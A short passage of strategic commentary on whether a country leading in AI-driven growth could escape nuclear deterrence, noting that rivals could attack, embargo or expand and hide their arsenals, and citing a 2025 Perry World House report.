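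The same commenter accepts that other countries could stop the leader with an attack or a very strong trade embargo, possibilities that Forethought deliberately sets aside. A nuclear-armed rival could threaten war well before it became helpless, and a hundredfold lead in output would not by itself protect the leader's cities. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether advanced AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more people destructive power. To escape deterrence, a leader would need a more specific advantage than faster growth, such as a way to find and destroy nearly all of a rival's missiles and submarines at once. A rival that expected this would have reason to act first, or to build more weapons and hide them better.
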